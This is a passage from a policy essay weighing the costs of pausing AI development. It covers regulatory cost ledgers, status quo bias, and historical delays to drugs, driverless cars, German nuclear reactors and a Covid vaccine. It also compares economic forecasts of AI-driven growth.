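| Repealing the pause | +10 | +20 | -10 | A saving of 10, plus one repeal to use as an offset |

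The pause makes people better off by 10, but the ledger records only its cost. The repeal earns the agency a credit even though it makes people worse off by 10. The agency could save that credit to offset the cost of an unrelated rule in a later year, or give it to another part of the same department.

Clark explains that when an agency lifts a restriction, it should count the full value of the activities that people had been missing. This includes consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, and producer surplus, which is roughly the seller's gain, less any fixed costs. If a hospital would pay $5 million for a diagnostic model and gets it for $3 million, its surplus is $2 million. The ledger would therefore credit the repeal of a pause with a large part of the benefits that the pause had delayed, as critics of delay want, but it leaves out the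 harms that the pause had delayed.

It is less certain whether lost lives would count. Robinson suggests treating what people put into a policy, such as labour and equipment, as costs, and its outcomes, such as changes in illness and death, as benefits. An effect that partly cancels a benefit would then be subtracted from the benefits rather than added to the costs. This choice doesn't change the net result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it determines whether the 24 deaths count in a ledger that includes only costs. If the pause is a safety rule whose benefit is fewer deaths from accidents, the 24 deaths from waiting partly cancel that benefit, so they are left out of the ledger along with the lives saved. If they are part of the value that patients lose when they cannot use the model, they are included. Clark tells agencies to follow their own past practice in ambiguous cases,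 but no agency has much past practice with AI pauses.

If a law requires an agency to decide every few years whether to permit or prohibit an activity, the baseline for each new decision is probably the existing rule. Oddly, the cost of a long pause would then be counted only once, and renewing the pause would count as costing nothing, however far behind would-be users had fallen. An informal request to delay a model, like the one that led OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, would probably not be counted at all, even though the public waited for weeks.

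Agencies must still weigh a rule's benefits against its costs under a 1993 order, so the ten-for-one rule does not by itself decide whether the government can impose a pause. In principle, the invented pause would pass that test but still need offsets. Repealing it would fail the test, despite the credit earned. A rule whose main direct benefit is national security can be exempt from the ten-for-one rule, but only if the agency and OMB's regulatory office also agree that it meets a further condition, such as having good cause to skip the usual public consultation. A pause meant to keep a model from helping people build weapons might meet those conditions. In an emergency, an agency can usually issue the rule first and find the offsets later.

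Defenders of a cost ledger can point out that governments limit their own spending without subtracting its benefits, and that a limit forces agencies to re-examine old rules. That is a fair argument for keeping the ledger alongside a full analysis, but only if somebody does the full analysis. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that the Trump administration's agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are now rolling back.

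A ledger of harms alone would be just as lopsided. On it, the hypothetical pause would score +20 and its repeal -20, and a longer pause would always score better as long as some danger remained. Nobody has officially adopted such a ledger, but a person who lists only the disasters that a pause might prevent is using one informally.

### Does the present deserve extra weight?

If every option gets a fair score, it should not matter which one is already in force. But people often prefer an arrangement because they already have it, a tendency that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one of their experiments, students imagined inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and chose among four investments, including shares in a moderately risky company and government securities. Some students inherited cash. Others learned that much of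 the money was already in one of the four investments, and that taxes and fees for moving it would be insignificant. Students chose an investment more often when the money was already in it.

The researchers found a similar pattern among Harvard employees choosing health insurance. Recently hired staff chose newly available plans more often than longer-serving colleagues did. Some of those colleagues may have had good reasons to keep their old plans, such as a doctor they liked, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment's, where moving the money cost almost nothing.

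This bias could help either side in a debate about AI, depending on which baseline people feel attached to. A pause preserves the status quo if they think of it as today's AI systems (the frozen baseline), but disturbs it if they think of it as the present pace of progress (the projected baseline).

The baseline can also change how someone with loss aversion ranks the options. Suppose someone weighs losses two and a half times as heavily as gains. If they start from the world today, AI's benefits are gains and its harms are losses. Immediate release has benefits of 100 and harms of 60, which count as 150, so it scores -50. The pause has benefits of 90 and harms of 40, which count as 100, so it scores -10, and they prefer the pause. If they start from immediate release, the pause gains them 20 in avoided harms and loses them 10 in benefits. That loss counts as 25, so the pause scores -5 against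 zero for immediate release, and they prefer the release. Their estimates and attitude to losses are the same in both cases. This may explain some arguments about pausing in which each side accuses the other of ignoring the obvious losses.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They were writing about technologies that might make people more intelligent. Many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and nearly everybody thinks that lowering it would. But then the present level must be at or near the best possible one, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Their test works like this:

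1. Someone believes that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask why the present level is better than those on either side of it.
4. If they can't explain this, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several good ways to answer at step 3. One is that evolution may already have tuned a quantity to suit humans. Another is that transition costs can make a change a bad idea even if the new state would be better. They reply that a transition happens once, while a lasting improvement continues to bring benefits. A third is risk, because nobody knows everything a change would do. They reply that the unknown effects may be good as well as bad, so uncertainty alone does not favour keeping things as they are.

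### Would the same people want AI a year sooner?

Under this test, a person who opposes delaying AI by a year should say whether they would welcome having it a year sooner, and vice versa.

Many of the people in this debate pass the test easily. Andreessen would presumably be glad to have everything a year earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares would be horrified by a faster pace, and Amodei already wants the industry to go somewhat slower. They may be badly wrong about the consequences, but none of them is defending the present pace merely because it is the present one. The test doesn't apply very well to Sacks, who objects to government approval, not to a slower pace. Someone who wants companies to set the pace, whatever it turns out to be, can consistently oppose both a government pause and a government subsidy.

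The test is hardest for people who say that both a pause and a faster pace would be reckless. They need to explain why the present speed is about right. If they oppose going faster because a catastrophe would be irreversible, that is also a reason to go slower, and if they oppose going slower because patients are dying, that is also a reason to go faster.

There is little reason to think that today's pace of AI development is the right one. It is set by competition, investors' money and the supply of chips. Companies do not bear most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to strangers, which suggests the pace is too fast. But they also fail to collect much of the value that their products create for users, which suggests it is too slow. No mechanism makes these two errors cancel out.

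Transition costs are a better answer here than they were for human intelligence. A one-year slowdown might leave data centres idle, break contracts and require a difficult agreement with China, and a one-year speed-up would need more chips and power stations. Someone who expects little gain from either change can reasonably say that neither is worth the trouble. The reply that a transition happens only once is weaker here, because a one-year shift is also a one-off change unless it alters the chance of a permanent catastrophe.

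The reply about unknown effects is also weaker for AI. It works if good and bad surprises are about equally large, but a surprisingly good AI system might bring cures a few years earlier than expected, while a surprisingly bad one might kill everyone. As Bostrom stresses, the world without advanced AI is also dangerous, so this asymmetry doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. It does mean that a person can cite risk without bias, as long as they accept what that risk implies about the present pace as well as a faster one.

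A person can also think that the best pace lies in the middle, and numbers show what this requires. Use the break-even point from the comparison between Grace and Andreessen: about three quarters of a percentage point of risk for a year's difference in timing, if AI would prevent every death. Take three people who think the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10% at the present pace:

| | Chance if AI comes a year sooner | Chance if it comes a year later | What they should favour |
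|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10.2% | 9.9% | Going faster |
| Second person | 11% | 9.5% | The present pace |
| Third person | 15% | 7% | Going slower |

The person in the middle row is consistent. Speeding up would add a full percentage point of risk, which is more than the extra year of benefits is worth. Slowing down would remove only half a percentage point, which is less than the lost year is worth. This makes sense if safety work has diminishing returns, but the person must believe that the returns fall below the break-even level at almost exactly the pace the industry happens to be moving. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the break-even level would fall to about 0.08 percentage points, and all three people should favour going slower.

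Some people who argue about AI risk suspect that governments would fail a simpler version of the test. Suppose officials can have advanced AI next year, or a year later with a risk of extinction that is 0.1 percentage points lower. If the plan is to have it later, they would probably refuse to accept the extra risk to get it sooner. If the plan is to have it next year, they might also refuse to delay it, since governments tolerate some risks of nuclear war that they could reduce by giving up other things they value. The two options are the same in both cases, so an official who gives both answers prefers whichever one is already planned.

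Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, is for people who still insist that the present level of intelligence is best. They imagine a chemical in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless someone reverses the therapy. Anyone who would leave the therapy in place accepts the higher intelligence they had opposed, despite its unknown effects and the trouble of adjusting to it, so those could hardly have been good reasons for opposing it.

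The same test applies to AI in either direction. Suppose a chip shortage is about to delay advanced AI by a year, and the government builds factories to keep it on schedule. Then the shortage ends early, and the new factories will bring AI a year sooner than planned. Someone who had opposed any speed-up should want the government to close some of the factories. Or suppose a discovery is about to bring AI forward by a year, and regulators introduce a waiting period to hold the original pace. The discovery turns out to be less useful than it seemed, so the waiting period will delay AI by a year. Someone who had opposed any slowdown should want to abolish it. If people would rather keep the factories or the waiting period, they were probably attached to the original schedule itself rather than to its consequences.

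But omission bias could interfere with this result, because in each story people must act to reverse the earlier decision but can accept the changed pace by doing nothing. A person who leaves the factories open may dislike acting, or may be thinking of the workers who would lose their jobs. A fairer version would have the factories close on a fixed date unless the government paid to keep them open, and the waiting period expire unless regulators renewed it.

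## What did delaying other technologies cost?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of what an AI pause would cost, but researchers have had decades to study delays to other technologies. They can see what happened with the delay, but they have to estimate what would have happened without it. Most disputes about their results are about that estimate.

### Two ways to get a drug wrong

An agency deciding whether to approve a new drug can make two mistakes. It can approve a drug that is useless or dangerous (a type I error), or reject or delay one that works (a type II error). A stricter standard of proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Bigger trials make both rarer, but they take longer, and patients go without the drug in the meantime.

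The best-known example of the first mistake is thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness around 1960. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies. Hardly any of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up the application for a little over a year by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence, and the link to birth defects came out during that time.

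The scandal led Congress to pass a stricter drug law unanimously in 1962. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, which already required companies to show that a drug was safe. The new law's most important addition was requiring companies to prove that a drug worked as well.

In the 12 years up to 1962, companies launched an average of 42 drugs a year containing a chemical never sold before. Over the next eight years the average was 16. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the 1962 law had caused. He used the earlier relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the prescription market to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 under the old rules. The prediction stayed near the old average, so he attributed almost the whole fall to the law. He concluded that patients had lost far more from the missing drugs than they had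 saved by not buying useless ones. Critics of the FDA came to call the slowdown the "drug lag".

This reconstruction can't easily separate the law's effect from that of the thalidomide scare, which frightened drug companies and doctors just as Congress changed the law. Companies would presumably have tested drugs more carefully, and abandoned more of them, even if Congress had done nothing. The number of new drugs was steady until 1962 and then dropped suddenly, which suggests a sudden cause, but both the law and the scare were sudden. Chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. Research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States. The law therefore probably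 caused a good part of the drug lag, though less than Peltzman thought.

A count of new drugs also doesn't show how good the missing ones would have been. New combinations of existing ingredients fell even more steeply, from 298 a year to 94, and losing many of those may not have hurt patients.

### How much proof should a drug need?

Regulators usually want a trial result that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of matching by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) replaced this fixed threshold with the one that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They used American data on the burden of each disease to set how much harm each mistake would do. In the 2015 working paper, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment,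 was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient.

An invented example shows how the best threshold can move so far. Suppose 100 useless drugs and 100 good ones go through trials of the same size, and the good drugs score two standard errors higher on average (a standard error measures how much a trial's result varies by chance).

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
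|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 48 |
| 27.9% | 28 | 8 |

The looser threshold lets through about 25 more useless drugs and about 40 more good ones. It is better if rejecting a good drug does more than about 60% as much harm as approving a useless one. That is very likely for a patient who will otherwise die within months, and much less likely for someone with a mild illness that existing drugs treat.

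But the example assumes that half the candidates are good. If companies knew that the standard was this loose, they would probably submit many more drugs that are unlikely to work. If there were only ten good drugs and the same 100 useless ones, regulators using the looser threshold would approve 25 more useless drugs but only four more good ones. The looser threshold would then be worthwhile only if rejecting a good drug were roughly six or more times as harmful as approving a useless one. The method also doesn't always favor a looser standard. A similar calculation for a heart failure device, based on patients' preferences, gives a threshold of 3.2%, close to the usual one.

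Fear of blame may give regulators a less respectable reason to err towards delay. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market organisation, argues that the FDA delays drugs too much because newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". This is plausible, but fear of blame can't be the full explanation, because an agency driven only by that fear would not be too lenient about prostate cancer drugs.

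### Driverless cars that are only slightly safer than people

RAND, an American research institute, asked in 2017 whether regulators should allow driverless cars on sale once they were a little safer than human drivers, or wait until they were nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, had no history to work from, so they simulated both worlds. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out one comparison in detail:

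| | Sell them when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| On sale to the public | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | Launch |
| Share of American driving reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people would buy the cars, how much they would drive and how safe ordinary cars would become. Selling the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most.

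Very little of the gain comes from the cars being 10% safer. If such cars did a twentieth of the driving in a year with 37,000 road deaths, they would prevent about 185 of them. Most of the gain comes later, because a technology that goes on sale earlier improves sooner and is already common by the time it is very safe. The model therefore relies on the assumption that the cars will not improve quickly unless many people use them. Kalra and Groves considered rapid improvement without wide deployment implausible. If they were wrong, companies could make the cars very safe without selling any mediocre ones, and the main harm from waiting would be that sales started later.

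Driverless cars have since followed neither scenario. Nobody could buy one in 2020, but that year Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. It then expanded one city at a time. Its fleet is still small, with close to 4,000 cars in 11 metropolitan areas, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its count, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, so human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185.

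A company's figures for its own product need an outside check, which *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. To make the two comparable, the researchers read accounts of 736 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About 22% met that standard, though the judgment is subjective. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

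So Waymo came close, about nine years early, to the safety that RAND expected in 2035, and it used thousands of cars instead of millions. This counts against the assumption that cars must go on general sale before they can learn. Waymo's cars still needed years on public roads, and a regulator who had kept them on test tracks until they were nearly perfect might have waited a very long time. The evidence fits a staged release better than either of RAND's policies.

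It also changes how much harm any further delay does. A rule that held back cars 10% safer than human drivers would have led to few extra deaths at first, but holding back cars with 82% fewer injury crashes does far more harm for every mile that people drive themselves instead. The uncertainty is greatest about deaths, which RAND's model counts. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's cars also stayed off freeways during the institute's study period, and its record doesn't cover cars from other companies.

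Kalra worried about a backlash. She told RAND that a bad crash involving even a fairly safe car could halt the industry, and that the right time to launch was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly safer than human drivers and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her spouse was then president of a driverless vehicle start-up, and said he had no influence on the report.) She was partly right about the backlash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to Teoh and colleagues, these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. But Waymo carried on, so the public evidently didn't turn against all driverless cars because of the worst ones.

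### What replaced Germany's nuclear reactors?

Germany shut down eight nuclear reactors in March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and soon decided to close the rest by 2022. Some of the reactors could have run into the 2030s, so Germany ended the use of an existing technology early rather than delaying a new one. But the accounting is much the same, because in both cases people go without a technology for some years and use something else in its place.

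In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. They trained a model to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce in each hour, given demand, weather, fuel prices and the other plants available. Then they ran it twice for the period up to 2017. In the second run, they reduced the amount the remaining plants had to produce by what the closed reactors would have supplied. The difference between the runs is the effect of the closures.

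The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced about 28 of these, imports 10 and gas 8, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The researchers estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for those deaths, valued at $7.9 million each. The fall in accident risk and nuclear waste was worth only about $0.2 billion.

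The death toll is less certain than the amount of coal. When the researchers used readings from air pollution monitors near the plants instead of the plants' reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

At $12 billion a year, the closures would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimates of Fukushima's cost are about $750 billion, so the closures would break even only if they prevented a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale. With the lowest published estimate of the closures' cost, the break-even chance would be nearer one in ten. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4%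 of the world's reactors. Even at the pessimistic end, that works out at about a 1% chance for Germany over 21 years. Someone would have to be extremely averse to nuclear accidents, or strongly distrust these estimates, to think the closures worthwhile on safety grounds.

Defenders of the phase-out say that this reconstruction leaves out the politics. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) calls the idea that Germany could have closed its coal plants first "revisionist history", arguing that it takes the growth of renewables for granted. If Germans built wind and solar power partly because they were giving up nuclear power, keeping the reactors would have left Germany with less renewable power as well as less coal power.

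This is the best objection to the study, and Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of it. They assumed that without the phase-out, Germany would have been producing 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity a year by 2017. That assumption lowered the estimated cost of the closures from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. By a rough extrapolation, the cost would disappear only if the phase-out were responsible for almost seven times as much extra renewable power. That seems unlikely, although we can't know how much renewable power Germany would have produced without the phase-out.

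The cost of closing Germany's last three reactors in April 2023 depends on how much less electricity would have come from coal and gas if they had kept running. A year after the closures, Fraunhofer ISE's *Status Quo* (2024) reported that renewables had replaced the reactors and that fossil generation had fallen. This is a weaker defence of the closures, because it only compares one year with the year before.

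The choice of replacement also helps explain why estimates of the total death toll differ so much. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts it at about 5,800, while the campaign group WePlanet (2026) puts it at 24,000. WePlanet assumes that until 2023 coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity. In the model by Jarvis and colleagues, hard coal replaced only a little over half, and imports replaced nearly a fifth.

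### Ten days without one vaccine

In April 2021, American health officials recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. Six of the nearly seven million people vaccinated, all women, had developed rare blood clots. Officials lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning.

The wait did little direct harm. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses given in the United States, and most people could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead. The wait mattered more for groups such as homeless people, for whom a single-dose vaccine was especially useful because they were hard to reach twice. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these ones worse.

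The effect on public confidence could easily have been much larger than either of these. Clots eventually killed nine of more than 18 million recipients, or about one in two million. If an unvaccinated adult had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying of Covid over the following year, and the pause put 10,000 people off vaccination for good, it would have led to about ten deaths, more than the clots caused. It would have saved about as many lives if it had instead persuaded 10,000 doubtful people to get vaccinated by showing that officials took side effects seriously.

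Opinion polls clearly show that the pause damaged trust in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. YouGov found that the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from about half to under 40%, while opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed. The effect on how many people got vaccinated is harder to judge. Vaccinations in the United States began to fall at about the time of the pause, and critics blamed officials for the decline. But by then many of the people keenest to be vaccinated already had been, so demand would probably have fallen anyway.

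Some people would have worried about clots even without the pause, but those critics tend to compare it with a world in which nobody did. Doctors had already reported the cases, and similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine had been in the European news for weeks. If American officials had carried on as normal and a newspaper had broken the story, confidence might have fallen further, though no poll can measure that. The pause reduced trust in one product, but it is still unclear whether it protected trust in vaccination as a whole.

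### What carries over to AI

Anyone who wants to apply these cases to AI should first look at what made them possible to study:

| Case | What people used meanwhile | How bad going ahead could plausibly get | Whose harm was easier to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Older drugs, or nothing | Thousands of injured patients before withdrawal | People injured by a bad drug |
| Driverless cars | Human drivers | A run of crashes before a recall | People hit by a driverless car |
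| German reactors | Coal, gas and imports | An accident costing hundreds of billions of dollars | People near a reactor that failed |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Two other vaccines | A few severe clots per million people | People who developed clots |

Jarvis and colleagues could estimate deaths because engineers know a great deal about coal plants. A hold on releasing a finished AI model can be almost as easy to study. The substitute is usually an older model or a rival's, and a hospital could compare how many diagnoses it misses with the new model and with the substitute. A pause on training is much harder to study because nobody has built the models it would prevent. Estimating their value is like Peltzman's attempt to value drugs that nobody had invented, which was the least reliable part of his work.

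The limit on the worst case may matter more. Thalidomide was a catastrophe for thousands of families, but companies stopped selling it and regulators learned from it. They could probably recover from a mistake with most AI products in the same way. RAND's argument for an early start relies on learning from crashes, but if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. There is also no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the accident record that let Jarvis and colleagues say a one-in-three chance was far too high.

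In all four cases the harm from going ahead was easier to trace than the harm from waiting. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that this is one reason why 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Everyone would notice a nuclear accident, but it is hard to attribute a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. The difference may be smaller for AI, because a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may not find out which model helped write the malicious code.

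The people a delay protects are hard to identify too. Nobody can name the Americans who were born healthy because Kelsey kept asking for evidence. Historians know there were many only because other countries had approved thalidomide, just as economists could test Peltzman's result only because Britain had a different law. If one country paused AI, researchers could compare it with the others, though its citizens would still be exposed to any danger that crossed borders. A worldwide pause would protect people better if the danger is real, but it would leave researchers no comparison country for measuring the harm done by the delay.

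## How are forecasts of forgone benefits built, and why do they disagree?

Estimating the benefits lost to an AI pause requires a forecast of what AI would have done without one. The most careful forecasts are economists' forecasts of economic output. Forecasts of lives saved are much rougher, and people often make them by multiplying the length of a delay by a death rate.

### One formula, two answers

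Suppose AI can help with 30% of the work that people do for pay, firms use it for 40% of that work, and it cuts labour costs by a third where they do. Total labour costs then fall by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.33, or about 4%. Labour accounts for roughly 60% of the cost of what an economy produces, so the same workers and machines can produce about 2.4% more. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

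In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to forecast AI's effect over ten years, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
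| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain in TFP per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the formula multiplies them, so the estimates differ by a factor of ten. The share of tasks that AI can affect accounts for nearly half of the gap. Raising that share alone to 60% in Acemoglu's version increases his estimated ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 2%.

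Acemoglu (2024) argued that most of AI's economic effects over a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. AI has improved so quickly since then that a forecast based on the tools of 2024 is probably too low, although the same rule would be safe for most inventions.

The formula also leaves out anything AI makes possible for the first time. It measures savings on work people already do, such as reviewing contracts, so it can't count a cure for a disease that nobody can treat today.

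### From under half a point to 15% a year

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the same multiplication into a larger model of the American economy, which also covers wages, investment and unemployment. Its three scenarios start from AI use in mid-2026 and run to the beginning of 2030, and the paper gives no probabilities for them. Without AI, the modelled economy grows by 2% a year and has 3.8% unemployment.

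| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

TFP is only 13.4% higher in the extreme scenario. GDP rises by much more because firms respond to AI by investing in more computers and other equipment. People can't consume the output that goes into this investment, so the rise in GDP overstates how much better off they are.

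The mid-2026 starting values partly support each side of the 2024 disagreement. On a measure the researchers call conservative, AI already affected about 14% of the economy's work, so Acemoglu's 20% for an entire decade looks low. But people used AI only about a tenth of the time on those tasks, far below Aghion and Bunel's 50%.

Faster research contributes very little to growth in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to pay off. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, partly because research in their model never improves AI itself. Still, their 15% growth rate isn't evidence that AI will have cured diseases by 2030, because almost none of that growth comes from discoveries.

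Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think growth of 4% to 5% a year is a much more reasonable expectation than double-digit growth for the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years and working back to a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

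On their account, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Firms automate work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and do not shift their spending to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
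5. AI automates research and speeds up technology in general.

If each of the five conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about 17%. The true chance could be much higher, because the conditions are related. An AI system that could automate research would probably automate a lot of other work too.

Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a much weaker claim than their forecast of 4% to 5%, since they would still win if growth reached 14%.

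### Why automating half the economy might add only 19%

Economists who expect modest growth usually point to "weak links", the tasks that delay everything else. If a law firm can draft a contract in a second but the client takes a week to sign it, faster drafting hardly helps. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey identifies this idea as a large part of the disagreement.

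To illustrate how strong the effect could be, Charles Jones, who worked on the three scenarios, calculates that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs (reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

A standard formula gives the same figure. If tasks making up a share *s* of the economy become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output multiplies by (1 − *s*) to the power of −σ/(1 − σ). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for having less of another. With *s* at one half, the results are:

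| Elasticity (σ) | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1,500% |

As σ approaches 1, the rise grows without limit. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Economists who agree about what AI will be able to do could therefore still disagree greatly about its effect on output.

Other models let the gains build on themselves. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. That is more growth in a single year than Jones's total, and it requires less automation. Moll and Imas explain how a textbook model can produce such results. Normally, a firm that buys more machines soon runs short of workers to use them. If the machines do the work themselves, the firm can keep expanding by reinvesting its earnings in more machines.

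The simple formula leaves out this reinvestment, so Jones's 19% may be too low. But a law firm that buys more AI still has to wait for its clients to sign documents. A simulation that makes such bottlenecks too easy to get around can overstate growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes some of their forecasts. The economists and AI experts in the study expected major progress in AI but economic growth close to today's. Even when asked to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030, they predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

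The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some of the economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Others pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence about a technology that might replace labour on a scale no earlier technology has. Construction times are a better reason for doubt, at least for the next few years.

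### Turning a growth forecast into the cost of a delay

Suppose AI will add one percentage point to annual growth for ten years, and a pause delays the start by a year. At the end of the first year, the economy is about 1% smaller than it would have been. The gap stays at about 1% while both versions of the economy grow at the faster rate, then closes in the eleventh year, when only the delayed economy is still getting the boost. The pause has cost about 1% of output in each of ten years, or about 10% of one year's output in total.

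A shortcut gives the same answer. When a gain builds up and then lasts, the cost of a delay is roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the full yearly gain. Here, AI would have raised output by about 10% after ten years, and the pause delays that gain by one year, so the cost is roughly 10% of one year's output.

The table applies this shortcut to the American economy, taking annual output as $30.6 trillion. The calculation assumes that each gain grows until the forecast ends and then stays constant, and that a pause postpones all of it. The last column uses a delay of two and a half days, which is about how much the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to cause.

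| Forecast | Full yearly gain | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a 2.5-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (TFP only) | 0.66% | $0.2 trillion | $1.4 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% | $0.5 trillion | $3.4 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel (TFP only) | 6.8% | $2.1 trillion | $14 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% | $2.5 trillion | $17 billion |
| Moll and Imas (ten years of 4.5% growth instead of 2%) | 27% | $8.4 trillion | $57 billion |
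| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32.4% | $9.9 trillion | $68 billion |

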